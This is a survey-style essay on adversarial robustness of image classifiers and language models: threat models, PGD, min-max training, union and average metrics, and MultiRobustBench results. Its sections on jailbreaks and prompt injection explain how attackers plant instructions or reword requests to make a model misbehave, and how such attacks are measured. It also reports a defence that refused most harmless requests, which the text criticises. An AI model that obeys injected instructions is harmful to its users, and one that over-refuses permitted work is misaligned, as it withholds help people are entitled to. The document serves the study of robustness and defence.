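# Robustness against many attack types at once, and local optima in adversarial training

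## Attacks, threat models and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The field developed mainly through work on image classifiers. An attacker can make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Most defences address one kind of alteration, but an attacker may use any kind, so researchers have begun to study whether a single model can withstand many.

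In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled 95.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they altered each image, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 3.5%.

### What an attacker may change

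A claim of robustness is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. It specifies what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. It also specifies the perturbation set, which is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe this set by an attack type and a strength, such as "l2 noise" and "0.5".

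The most studied attack types add noise whose size is limited by a norm, a measure of how large a change is. An image is a list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a perturbation is a list of amounts to add to them. The l-infinity norm is the largest of these amounts, ignoring signs, so an l-infinity limit lets the attacker change every number in the image, but only slightly. The l1 norm is the sum of the amounts, also ignoring signs, so an l1 limit lets the attacker change a few numbers drastically if the rest barely change. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared amounts), and an l2 limit allows something in between.

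*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses CIFAR-10 perturbation limits of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. None of the three sets of allowed perturbations contains another. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 0.03 meets the l-infinity limit, but the perturbation has an l2 size of about 1.66 and an l1 size of about 92, both over the limit. Changing one number by 0.5 meets the l2 and l1 limits but is almost seventeen times the l-infinity limit. Changing twelve numbers from 0 to 1 gives an l1 size of exactly 12, which is allowed, but an l2 size of about 3.5, which is not. A perturbation with an l2 size of 0.5 spread evenly over the image meets the l2 limit but has an l1 size of nearly 28.

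Many harmless-looking changes fit no norm limit. Shifting a picture of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel turns many pixels from dark to light, though people would still see the same picture. Spatial attacks exploit this by shifting, rotating or slightly warping the image, while colour attacks change its tones. Dai and colleagues also list simulated weather, distortions based on JPEG compression, and patches, where the attacker can change only a small region, but in any way.

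Perceptual-distance attacks limit changes to an image using a measure meant to be closer to what a person would notice. The attacker feeds the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$ to a trained network and must keep the distance between their internal activations, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$, small, with no direct limit on how much the pixels change. The resulting perturbations still depend on the choice of distance and search algorithm. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) replaced the l2 distance between activations with an l1 distance and got perturbations with a different pattern. Changing the search algorithm also changed the pattern.

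### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models have their own versions of the problem. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Unlike a jailbreaker, the user in a prompt injection may have done nothing wrong.

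Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers both adversarial images and jailbreaks. In both cases, somebody searches a space of possible inputs for one that makes the model misbehave. The perturbation set is harder to define for text. There is no obvious counterpart to a limit of 0.03, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. Success is also harder to recognise, because deciding whether a reply is objectionable takes more judgement than checking whether an image label is wrong, and automatic judges make mistakes. Before relying on one to compute attack success rates, Robey compared six of them with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses.

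### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong answer or gives the right one with little confidence. Adversarial training does the same on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

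Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the weights, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The inner problem, the maximisation inside the brackets, is to find the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for fixed weights. The outer problem, the minimisation, is to find weights that make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible.

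This formula is appealing because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst loss over $S$ is low enough for an input, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses. But both halves of the formula are hard to solve. A neural network's loss has many peaks and valleys, both as the input changes and as the weights change, so there is no general method for finding the highest peak or the deepest valley. Even a good solution may not be useful. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

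### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker increases the loss, but the method is called descent because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. With an l-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number increases.
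3. Keep only the signs, and move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it back to $\varepsilon$, and keep every number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.50, 0.20), with $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.04$. After a few rounds, the perturbation is (+0.08, −0.02) and the gradient there is (0.3, −1.5). The gradient's signs are plus and minus, so the attacker adds (+0.04, −0.04) and reaches (+0.12, −0.06). The change to the left pixel is over the limit, so the attacker reduces it to +0.10. The new perturbation is (+0.10, −0.06), and the attacked image is (0.60, 0.14).

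For other norms, the attacker changes both the step and the projection. Maini and colleagues define the step as the move of size $\alpha$ in the chosen norm that raises the loss fastest. An l2 step from the same gradient would be roughly (+0.008, −0.039), which mostly changes the right pixel, and a pure l1 step would be (0, −0.04), which changes only that pixel.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. To check whether PGD came close to the worst case, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima of the loss, which were far apart but had very similar values. This is decent evidence that PGD does about as well as an attack using only gradients can. As they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out a much higher maximum that such attacks rarely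 reach.

Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, well past their default number of steps and found that the defaults mostly stopped the search too early. A loss curve that rises and then flattens also reveals little about the model under attack, though it is often taken as a sign that the attack has finished. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two adversarially trained models whose mean losses at the end of PGD differed by only 0.052 but whose accuracies under attack differed by nearly 60 percentage points.

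### Danskin's theorem

Suppose the attacker has found the worst perturbation for an image, and the defender now wants to improve the weights. There is an apparent complication. As the weights change, the worst perturbation changes with them, and it looks as though the defender must take that movement into account. A theorem of J. M. Danskin, from a 1967 book on max-min problems and weapons allocation, removes the complication. Write $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights, $S$ is closed and bounded, and there is a single worst perturbation $\delta^*$, then

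$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y).$$

The defender can hold the worst example fixed and take an ordinary training step on it. This works because, at the worst point, a slight adjustment gains the attacker nothing to first order, so the adjustment drops out of the gradient. Adversarial training repeats this cycle of attacking, holding the resulting example fixed and updating the model.

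Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their loss isn't smooth everywhere, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a point where smoothness fails. The larger problem is that PGD finds a perturbation with high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Maini and colleagues concede that the theorem then "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues partly address this by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region $S'$ around it, so the update lowers the loss against an attacker confined to $S'$. This doesn't guarantee a lower loss against an attacker who can use all of $S$.

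Liang and colleagues give a small example of how badly an approximate attack can mislead training. The model has one weight $\theta$, the attacker picks a number $x'$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\max(\theta x',0)^2$. At $\theta=1$ the worst choice is $x'=1$, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to the weight is 2, so training on that input would reduce $\theta$. But the loss is flat at $x'=0$, and a gradient attack that starts there stays there. The weight gradient is also zero at that point, so training stops and the model remains as vulnerable as before.

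Full-sized networks behave similarly when the training attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on a one-step attack, essentially a single round of PGD with a large step, and it scored 95.1% against that attack but 0.0% against PGD. The network they trained on PGD scored 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved a bound on how close training comes to a point where the weights can settle. One part of the bound shrinks as training goes on, but the other is proportional to how far the attack falls short of a peak, and further training doesn't remove it. Their measure of this shortfall is zero wherever the loss is flat, so the stuck attack at $x'=0$ scores as perfect, which makes the result less reassuring. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the loss has a single peak within the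 perturbation set, which is hard to reconcile with the many scattered peaks that Mądry and colleagues observed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a more exact attack wasn't better at every stage of training. Using the one-step attack for the first 20 passes through the data and PGD afterwards gave a more robust network than using PGD throughout.

Even if an attack finds an exact worst-case perturbation, training on it may not reduce the worst-case loss when several perturbations tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample to the version of the theorem that Mądry and colleagues had used. For example, a model might have two weights, $u$ and $v$, both at zero, and two equally bad perturbations, A with loss $1+u+v$ and B with loss $1-2u+v$. If the defender trains on A and lowers both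 weights by 0.1, the loss on A drops to 0.8, but the loss on B, and so the worst-case loss, rises to 1.1. A smaller step in the same direction would also raise the worst-case loss. Lowering $v$ alone would reduce both losses.

Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster than plain PGD early in training, but PGD did better on networks with some very common components, and they say current theory can't explain why. Adversarial examples that do exactly equal damage may be rare in practice, but near-ties are enough to cause trouble when steps are large. A defender who trains against several attack types should expect near-ties, since the worst l1 change to an image and the worst l-infinity change may do almost equal damage.

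Gradient masking occurs when a model's loss surface misleads gradient-based attacks, so the model looks more robust than it is. The adversarial examples still exist, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes the local gradient as no longer pointing usefully towards the nearest ones.

The discussion so far assumes a single perturbation set $S$, fixed before training begins. The min-max objective counts only losses inside $S$, so even a perfect solution for l-infinity noise does not guarantee robustness to a rotation, or to switching twelve numbers from 0 to 1. This leaves open how training on one perturbation set affects robustness to the others.

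## How robustness against many attacks is measured

A comprehensive defence would keep a model accurate on ordinary inputs and under any attack, including attacks the defender never saw. Researchers use several formulas to score how well a model meets these requirements, and the choice of formula can change which of two models looks better.

### Average error and union error

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set out the two basic measures. Suppose there are $n$ attack types with perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$. Write $R(f;S)$ for the share of inputs on which at least one perturbation in $S$ makes the model $f$ give a wrong label. Then

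$$R_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(f;S_i),\qquad R_{\text{union}}=R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n).$$

Average robust accuracy, $1-R_{\text{avg}}$, measures accuracy against attackers who each use one attack type, while union accuracy, $1-R_{\text{union}}$, measures it against an attacker who can try every type on every input and needs only one to work.

Take an invented model that labels ten images correctly when nobody alters them, and three attacks:

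| Attack | Images the model gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Rotation | 2, 4, 5 | 70% |
| Colour change | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Average robust accuracy is about 67%, but union accuracy is 30%, half the accuracy under the most damaging single attack. Union accuracy depends on how much the model's failures overlap. If noise and rotation succeeded only on images where colour changes also succeeded, union accuracy would be 60%. If no two attacks succeeded on the same image, it would be 0%. The three separate accuracies would be the same in every case, so calculating union accuracy requires a record of which attacks succeeded on which inputs.

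Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different attack type, may be robust to neither type.

Union accuracy can still overstate a model's robustness, because an attacker may mix attack types on a single image, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing two kinds of norm-limited noise does not help the attacker against a linear classifier, which labels an input by a weighted sum of its numbers. But they also proved that, in a simple artificial task, mixing noise with rotation fools linear classifiers more often than choosing one or the other for each image. They saw the same pattern in neural networks trained on real images.

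### What the defender knows

A model's score also depends on whether the defender knew which attacks were coming. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe this as a game. The rules fix a set $K$ of attacks that may occur once the model is in use. They also fix the defender's knowledge set, $K_{\text{learner}}$, which contains the attacks the defender may use information about while building the model. The defender then produces a model $h$ and wins if

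$$\frac{\text{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\text{err}(h^*;K)}\le\gamma .$$

The denominator is the lowest error that any permitted model could reach, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance agreed in advance. If the best possible model is wrong on 40% of attacked inputs and $\gamma$ is 1.25, the defender wins with an error of up to 50%. This test is lenient when attacks are hard. With the same $\gamma$, if the best possible error were 85%, a model that was wrong every time would win.

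The game has three cases:

- With full knowledge, the two sets are the same.
- With partial knowledge, they overlap but differ, so the defender may face unforeseen attacks.
- With no knowledge, they have nothing in common, as when a defender prepares for faint noise and the attacker uses visible patches.

The same model can fall under all three, depending on which attacks it is tested on. If a defender trains on l2 and l-infinity noise, testing on those two counts as full knowledge, testing on those and rotations counts as partial knowledge, and testing on rotations alone counts as no knowledge. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for images. Attackers can still use known attacks, but nobody can list every change that leaves a picture recognisable.

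This definition of knowledge also covers model selection. If a defender never trains on rotations but keeps whichever saved version of a model resists them best, the defender has used information about rotations, and rotation no longer counts as an unforeseen attack.

In the game, "err" can mean an average error weighted by how often each attack occurs, a list of errors with a separate tolerance for each attack, or the error under the single worst attack type. The last is easy to confuse with union error, but in the ten-image example, error under the worst attack type is 40% and union error is 70%.

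### The competitiveness ratio

Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, and Dai and colleagues argue that this biases both average and union accuracy. If one attack is so strong that no model beats random guessing, union accuracy on ten classes can't rise above about 10%, however much a defender improves the model elsewhere. Their competitiveness ratio corrects for this by dividing the model's accuracy under each attack $P$ by $\text{acc}^*(P)$, the best accuracy any model achieves under that attack:

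$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)} .$$

Suppose a model scores 45%, 60% and 2% under three attacks, and the best specialist for each scores 50%, 80% and 20%. Expressed as percentages, the ratios are 90, 75 and 10, so the average competitiveness ratio is 58.3 and the worst-case ratio is 10. The average barely reflects that the third attack nearly always succeeds. The *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard showed a similar gap, with a highest average score of 67.76 and a highest worst-case score of 3.30.

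The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Adding up the accuracies before dividing gives 107/150, or 71.3, because attacks that are easier to resist then count for more. Dai and colleagues also found higher scores this way. When they similarly changed the worst-case ratio, dividing the model's lowest accuracy by the lowest specialist accuracy, the top three models stayed the same but their order reversed.

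The true value of $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is unknown, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, directly on each attack and averaging three runs. A better network can therefore score above 100, which they accept because they want better architectures to score higher. But a weak specialist also raises the score. If the second specialist above had reached only 40%, the same model's average ratio would have been 83.3 instead of 58.3.

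A useless model can also have a high ratio. If the specialist for some attack reaches only 12% accuracy, a model that matches it scores 100 on that attack. The ratio doesn't measure overlap between failures, so every version of the ten-image example would get the same score. The average also depends on which attacks are included. The leaderboard gives equal weight to nine attack types at twenty strengths each, plus the case of no attack. Two of the nine are based on JPEG compression, so adding a third would give JPEG attacks more influence.

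### The stability constant

Attackers need not respect the strength a defender trained for. A defender may train on l2 noise of up to 0.50 and then face noise of 0.51, and accuracy should barely fall. The stability constant measures whether accuracy changes sharply between attacks of similar difficulty:

$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

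Here $P_1$ is an attack the defender knew about, $P_2$ is any other attack in the test, and $s(P)$ is the attack's difficulty. Dai and colleagues use the specialist's error as the difficulty and compare only attacks whose difficulties differ by at most $\alpha$, which they set to 3 percentage points. Lower values of the metric are better.

Suppose a model has 68% accuracy on the noise it trained on, and the specialist's error on that noise is 30%. On slightly stronger noise, the model's accuracy is 66% and the specialist's error is 31%, so the drop in accuracy divided by the rise in error is 0.02/0.01, or 2. On a rotation, the model's accuracy is 28% and the specialist's error is 32%, so the ratio is 0.40/0.02, or 20. The stability constant is the larger ratio, 20. A patch attack with a specialist error of 45% would fall outside the 3-point window and wouldn't count, even if the model got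 every patched image wrong.

Dividing by the difference in difficulty makes the constant very sensitive to small errors in the measured difficulties. If accuracy drops by 50 points between two attacks whose difficulties differ by 0.01 points, the constant is 5,000, and most values on the leaderboard are in the thousands.

A low stability constant doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. A model that labelled every image "cat" would have the same accuracy under every attack, which would give it the best possible constant, zero. One model on the leaderboard had a constant of 1.75, while the others ranged from about 458 to 5,823, but its worst-case competitiveness ratio was only 2.47. Its developers had trained it without adversarial examples, so its knowledge set contained only the case of no attack, and few attacks were close enough in difficulty to compare. Narrowing the window to 1 point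 reduced its constant to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend comparing stability constants only between models trained on the same attacks.

### At least one successful attack

For language models, researchers usually report attack success rate, so lower numbers are better. *MIXAT* (2025), which introduces a way of training language models against jailbreaks, carries the union measure over to them as the At Least One Attack Success Rate:

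$$\text{ALO-ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{a\in A}J(d,a).$$

$D$ is a set of harmful requests, $A$ is a set of attacks, and $J(d,a)$ is 1 if a judge decides that attack $a$ succeeded on request $d$, and 0 otherwise. The defence fails on a request if any attack in $A$ succeeds.

The paper's results for R2D2, an earlier defence, show why this matters. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request. On 40 harmful requests, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, but an attack that rewrote the requests to make them persuasive succeeded on 65%. At least one of the six attacks succeeded on 77.5% of the requests, although their mean success rate was only about 23%. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

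Different settings of a single attack type can also succeed on different requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one jailbreak method on the model Mistral-7B in nine settings. The best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, but for 88% of requests at least one setting succeeded. They recommend publishing all three figures. An evaluation that tests this method in only one setting would miss some of the requests on which it works.

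Repeated attempts have a similar effect, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 98% over 392 attempts. They chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one jailbreak method 392 responses per request and the other only one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, are therefore weak evidence about which method was better.

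Repeating a harmful request makes a harmful reply more likely, even without a jailbreak. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model. They got at least one harmful reply for 58% of the requests within 5 attempts and for 98% within 80. When comparing similar attacks, they fix the total number of attempts, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule that counts a success only if every attempt works, with probability $p^K$. This measures how reliable an attack is, but a defender facing someone who can retry freely needs to know how often at least one attempt works.

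Mistakes by the judge distort all these rates. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for one attempt is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true rates are both 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise found that changing the judge changes which attacks look most effective.

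Measures that count a success when at least one attack works are more sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, and its mistakes were independent, six attacks that never work would still appear to have a combined success rate of about 26%.

### Guarding against empty success

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Robey proposes four requirements for a jailbreak defence that help to rule out this kind of success:

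- Attack mitigation: the defence reduces the success of attacks, including attacks adapted to it.
- Non-conservatism: the model still gives useful, realistic answers.
- Efficiency: the defence avoids retraining the model and needs few extra queries.
- Compatibility: the defence works with different models, including those whose weights are private.

Any worthwhile defence must meet the first two requirements. The other two are more debatable as general standards. Robey proposed them alongside SmoothLLM, a defence that wraps around an existing model and needs no retraining. Adversarial training changes a model's weights, so it fails the efficiency requirement however robust the resulting model is.

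For image classifiers, the main check on usefulness is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images the model labels correctly. For language models, a test of general knowledge isn't enough. The R2D2 model scored 56.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the undefended model scored 56.2%. But R2D2 complied with only 30% of a set of harmless questions worded like harmful ones, while the undefended model complied with all of them. On XSTest, a larger set of 250 harmless requests, compliance fell from 98.8% to 33.6%. Part of R2D2's apparent robustness may have come from refusing anything that looked suspicious.

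Defences against prompt injection can have similar drawbacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the defences that suppressed a fixed attack often made the model much less useful for ordinary tasks.

The attacks used in testing also need to be strong, because a weak or buggy attack makes models look more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that public libraries often contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that some perform worse than the originals or have bugs.

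Even a well-implemented attack can be a poor test if its designer knew nothing about the defence. Robey calls adaptive attacks, which target the defended model directly, the "gold standard" for evaluation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one, which could revise its injected text based on earlier results. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with strong adaptive attacks, and none withstood them.

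An adaptive attack that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Robey couldn't compute gradients through SmoothLLM, so the adaptive test attacked a substitute and transferred the resulting attacks to SmoothLLM. They were no stronger than ordinary attacks, but a better substitute might have produced a different result. *AutoDojo* found that its own adaptive attack sometimes did worse than fixed ones, especially against weak defences, so testers should include both kinds when they compute a union.

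### Worst case or weighted average

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the worst case. Tramèr and Boneh argue that average error shows most clearly how robustness to one attack type trades off against robustness to another, but that union error is the more natural measure for security, since an attacker who can choose between attacks will use whichever one works.

A defender who knows how often each attack occurs might prefer a weighted average, which the game of Dai and colleagues allows. Suppose three attack types make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the attacks a company sees. Model A has accuracies of 90%, 90% and 20% on them, and model B has 60% on each. Model A has the higher weighted average, 89.3% to 60%, but model B has the higher accuracy on the worst attack type, 60% to 20%.

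The disagreement is largely about whether those frequencies would stay the same after the company deployed the model. A weighted average makes sense for natural disturbances such as fog, which doesn't become more common because a camera handles it badly. But a fraudster who discovers the third attack will use it more, and model A's accuracy could fall towards 20%. Since past frequencies are a poor guide to what such an attacker will do, union accuracy is the better main figure for these cases, with the separate accuracies published beside it to show where the model fails.

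A related dispute concerns perturbations within one attack type. Standard robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any allowed perturbation fools the model, however rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, instead study probabilistic robustness, the chance that the model is right after a random perturbation $\delta$:

$$\text{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

If one rotation angle in a thousand fools the model on an image, the image counts as a failure in worst-case testing, but the model's probabilistic robustness on it is 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022) similarly consider worst-case training overly conservative and aim for robustness to most perturbations. This standard is reasonable for accidental rotations,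 but an attacker who searches for the one bad angle can find it.

Training against worst-case attacks may work better even when robustness is measured by an average. Across 229 image models, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually gave better worst-case and probabilistic robustness than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Those methods kept clean accuracy higher, though, which may matter more to a defender who expects few attacks.

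## The case that existing defences cover only part of the attack space

A defended model can do well on average and still have one weakness that an attacker can use on almost every input. On one view, most existing defences hold up against the attacks their developers prepared for and some similar ones, but other attacks get past them nearly every time.

### Sixteen image classifiers against 180 attacks

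For image classifiers, the main evidence comes from the *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard. In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 results. Three types were l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, and a fourth limited changes by perceptual distance. Two spatial attacks moved pixels. StAdv shifted each pixel by its own small amount, while the elastic attack smoothed the shifts so that nearby pixels moved together. ReColor changed the colours, and two JPEG attacks added noise to the image's compressed form.

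One model was trained without attacks, and the others were trained only on norm-limited noise or on perceptual-distance attacks. If unaltered images count as a test condition, training covered 16 of the 181 conditions for the models trained on all three kinds of noise, and 21 for those trained on perceptual-distance attacks.

The scores are competitiveness ratios, so 100 means that a model did as well as a specialist trained on the same attack. The top three models in each ranking were:

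| Ranking | Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | l2 noise, with extra data | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | l1, l2 and l-infinity noise | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | Perceptual distance | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | Perceptual distance | 71.58% | 3.04 |
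| Worst case, 3rd | None | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The average scores are respectable. The model in second place was trained only on l2 noise, so some of its robustness must have carried over to attacks it wasn't trained on. But even the best worst-case score is close to zero, and the three models with the best worst-case scores had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16. Dai and colleagues suspect a trade-off between worst-case robustness and clean accuracy.

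Spatial attacks were generally the hardest to resist. Averaged over all twenty strengths, the best model on StAdv scored 50.35 and the best on the elastic attack scored 38.48. Neither model was in the top three on overall average, so choosing a model by that average would have missed the best ones for the hardest attacks.

Existing defences have gaps even when the attacks are limited to noise. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image models by their resistance to one type of noise at a time. On average, the models' worst-case accuracy across several norms was 23.5 percentage points lower than their accuracy under l-infinity noise. Models trained on l-infinity noise were usually weakest against l1 noise.

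### What a ratio of 3.30 means

A ratio of 3.30 means that the defended model's accuracy on the attacked images is 3.30% of the specialist's. If the specialist labels 60% of the images correctly, the defended model labels 1.98% correctly. Even if the specialist were perfect, the model's accuracy would be only 3.30%, whereas guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Every model on the leaderboard therefore did worse than guessing under at least one attack.

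A network can do worse than chance because the attacker searches for a change to the image that produces a wrong answer. Changing the image would not affect a model that ignored it and guessed.

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues quote the result as 3.30% robustness against the worst-case attack. That figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under that attack, and the true accuracy is lower unless the specialist made no mistakes.

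These scores date from 2023, and the MultiRobustBench website accepts new defences. At least one later method with much broader training did not beat the best 2023 average. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed a method for fine-tuning models on 21 attack types and tested it on the benchmark with four network designs. The average ratios ranged from 51.89 to 61.87. Their model with the same design as the third-placed model in the table scored 61.05, slightly below that model's 63.54, but their method used only about a twelfth of the computation. They reported only average ratios on the benchmark, so their results do not show whether the worst case has improved.

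### Larger networks, more data and longer training

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the usual ways of improving a network would help, by varying its size, the amount of data and the length of training. They trained networks on perceptual-distance attacks, l-infinity noise, l2 noise, and a mixture of l1, l2 and l-infinity noise. To save computation, they used quicker noise attacks than on the leaderboard, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

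Of four network sizes, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, the two smaller ones generally had higher ratios, both on average and in the worst case. After l-infinity training, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but lower ratios. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more likely to overfit to the attack types they train on. After perceptual-distance training, however, the larger networks tended to do better in their worst results on StAdv and ReColor.

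Extra training data raised the average ratio but seldom the worst-case ratio. Adding a million synthetic images to the training of ResNet-18 improved the average for every kind of training, to as much as 69.14 for training with perceptual-distance attacks. The worst-case ratio hardly changed after perceptual-distance or l-infinity training, and it fell after l2 training. It rose only after training on the mixture of three kinds of noise, so extra data may help the worst case more when training already covers several attack types.

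The results for individual attack types help explain why the worst-case score was so hard to improve. After perceptual-distance training, extra data made the networks better at resisting noise and JPEG attacks, but considerably worse at resisting StAdv and ReColor. It did not help against the elastic attack, which largely determined the worst-case score.

Longer training had a similar effect. Over 200 passes through the data, the average ratio generally rose while the worst-case ratio fell. With l2 or l-infinity training, most of the fall happened in the first 50 passes. An untrained network is essentially guessing, so it gets about 10% of images right under any attack. As it learns to use what is in the image, attacks can begin to mislead it.

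With perceptual-distance training, the worst-case ratio fell only for the elastic attack. Dai and colleagues therefore added elastic attacks of strength 0.7 and trained on whichever of the two attacks gave the higher loss. The results barely changed. This negative result is useful but limited, because the benchmark's elastic attacks go well above 0.7 and the worst-case score may have come from those stronger attacks.

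### Overpowered and unfamiliar attacks

One objection to the benchmark is that it includes changes too strong for any model to resist. Its l-infinity noise goes up to 0.1, about three times the limit the models trained with, and its l2 noise goes up to 2.5, five times the limit. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy only partly corrects for this. If an attack is so strong that the specialist gives every image the same label and gets 10% right, a defended model with 0.3% accuracy would have a ratio of 3%, even though the specialist has learned nothing useful either. Some of the worst-case scores could come from attacks like this.

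The averages for the spatial attacks are better evidence because they cover mild settings as well as severe ones. On elastic attacks, the best of the 16 models had a ratio of only 38.48. The comparison somewhat favours the specialists, because each had trained at exactly the strength used in the test, and Dai and colleagues kept the saved version that did best on the test images. But these advantages are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

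Most of the models had never trained on the attacks that beat them, so the benchmark shows that robustness does not spread far enough by itself. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to resist these attacks by training on them.

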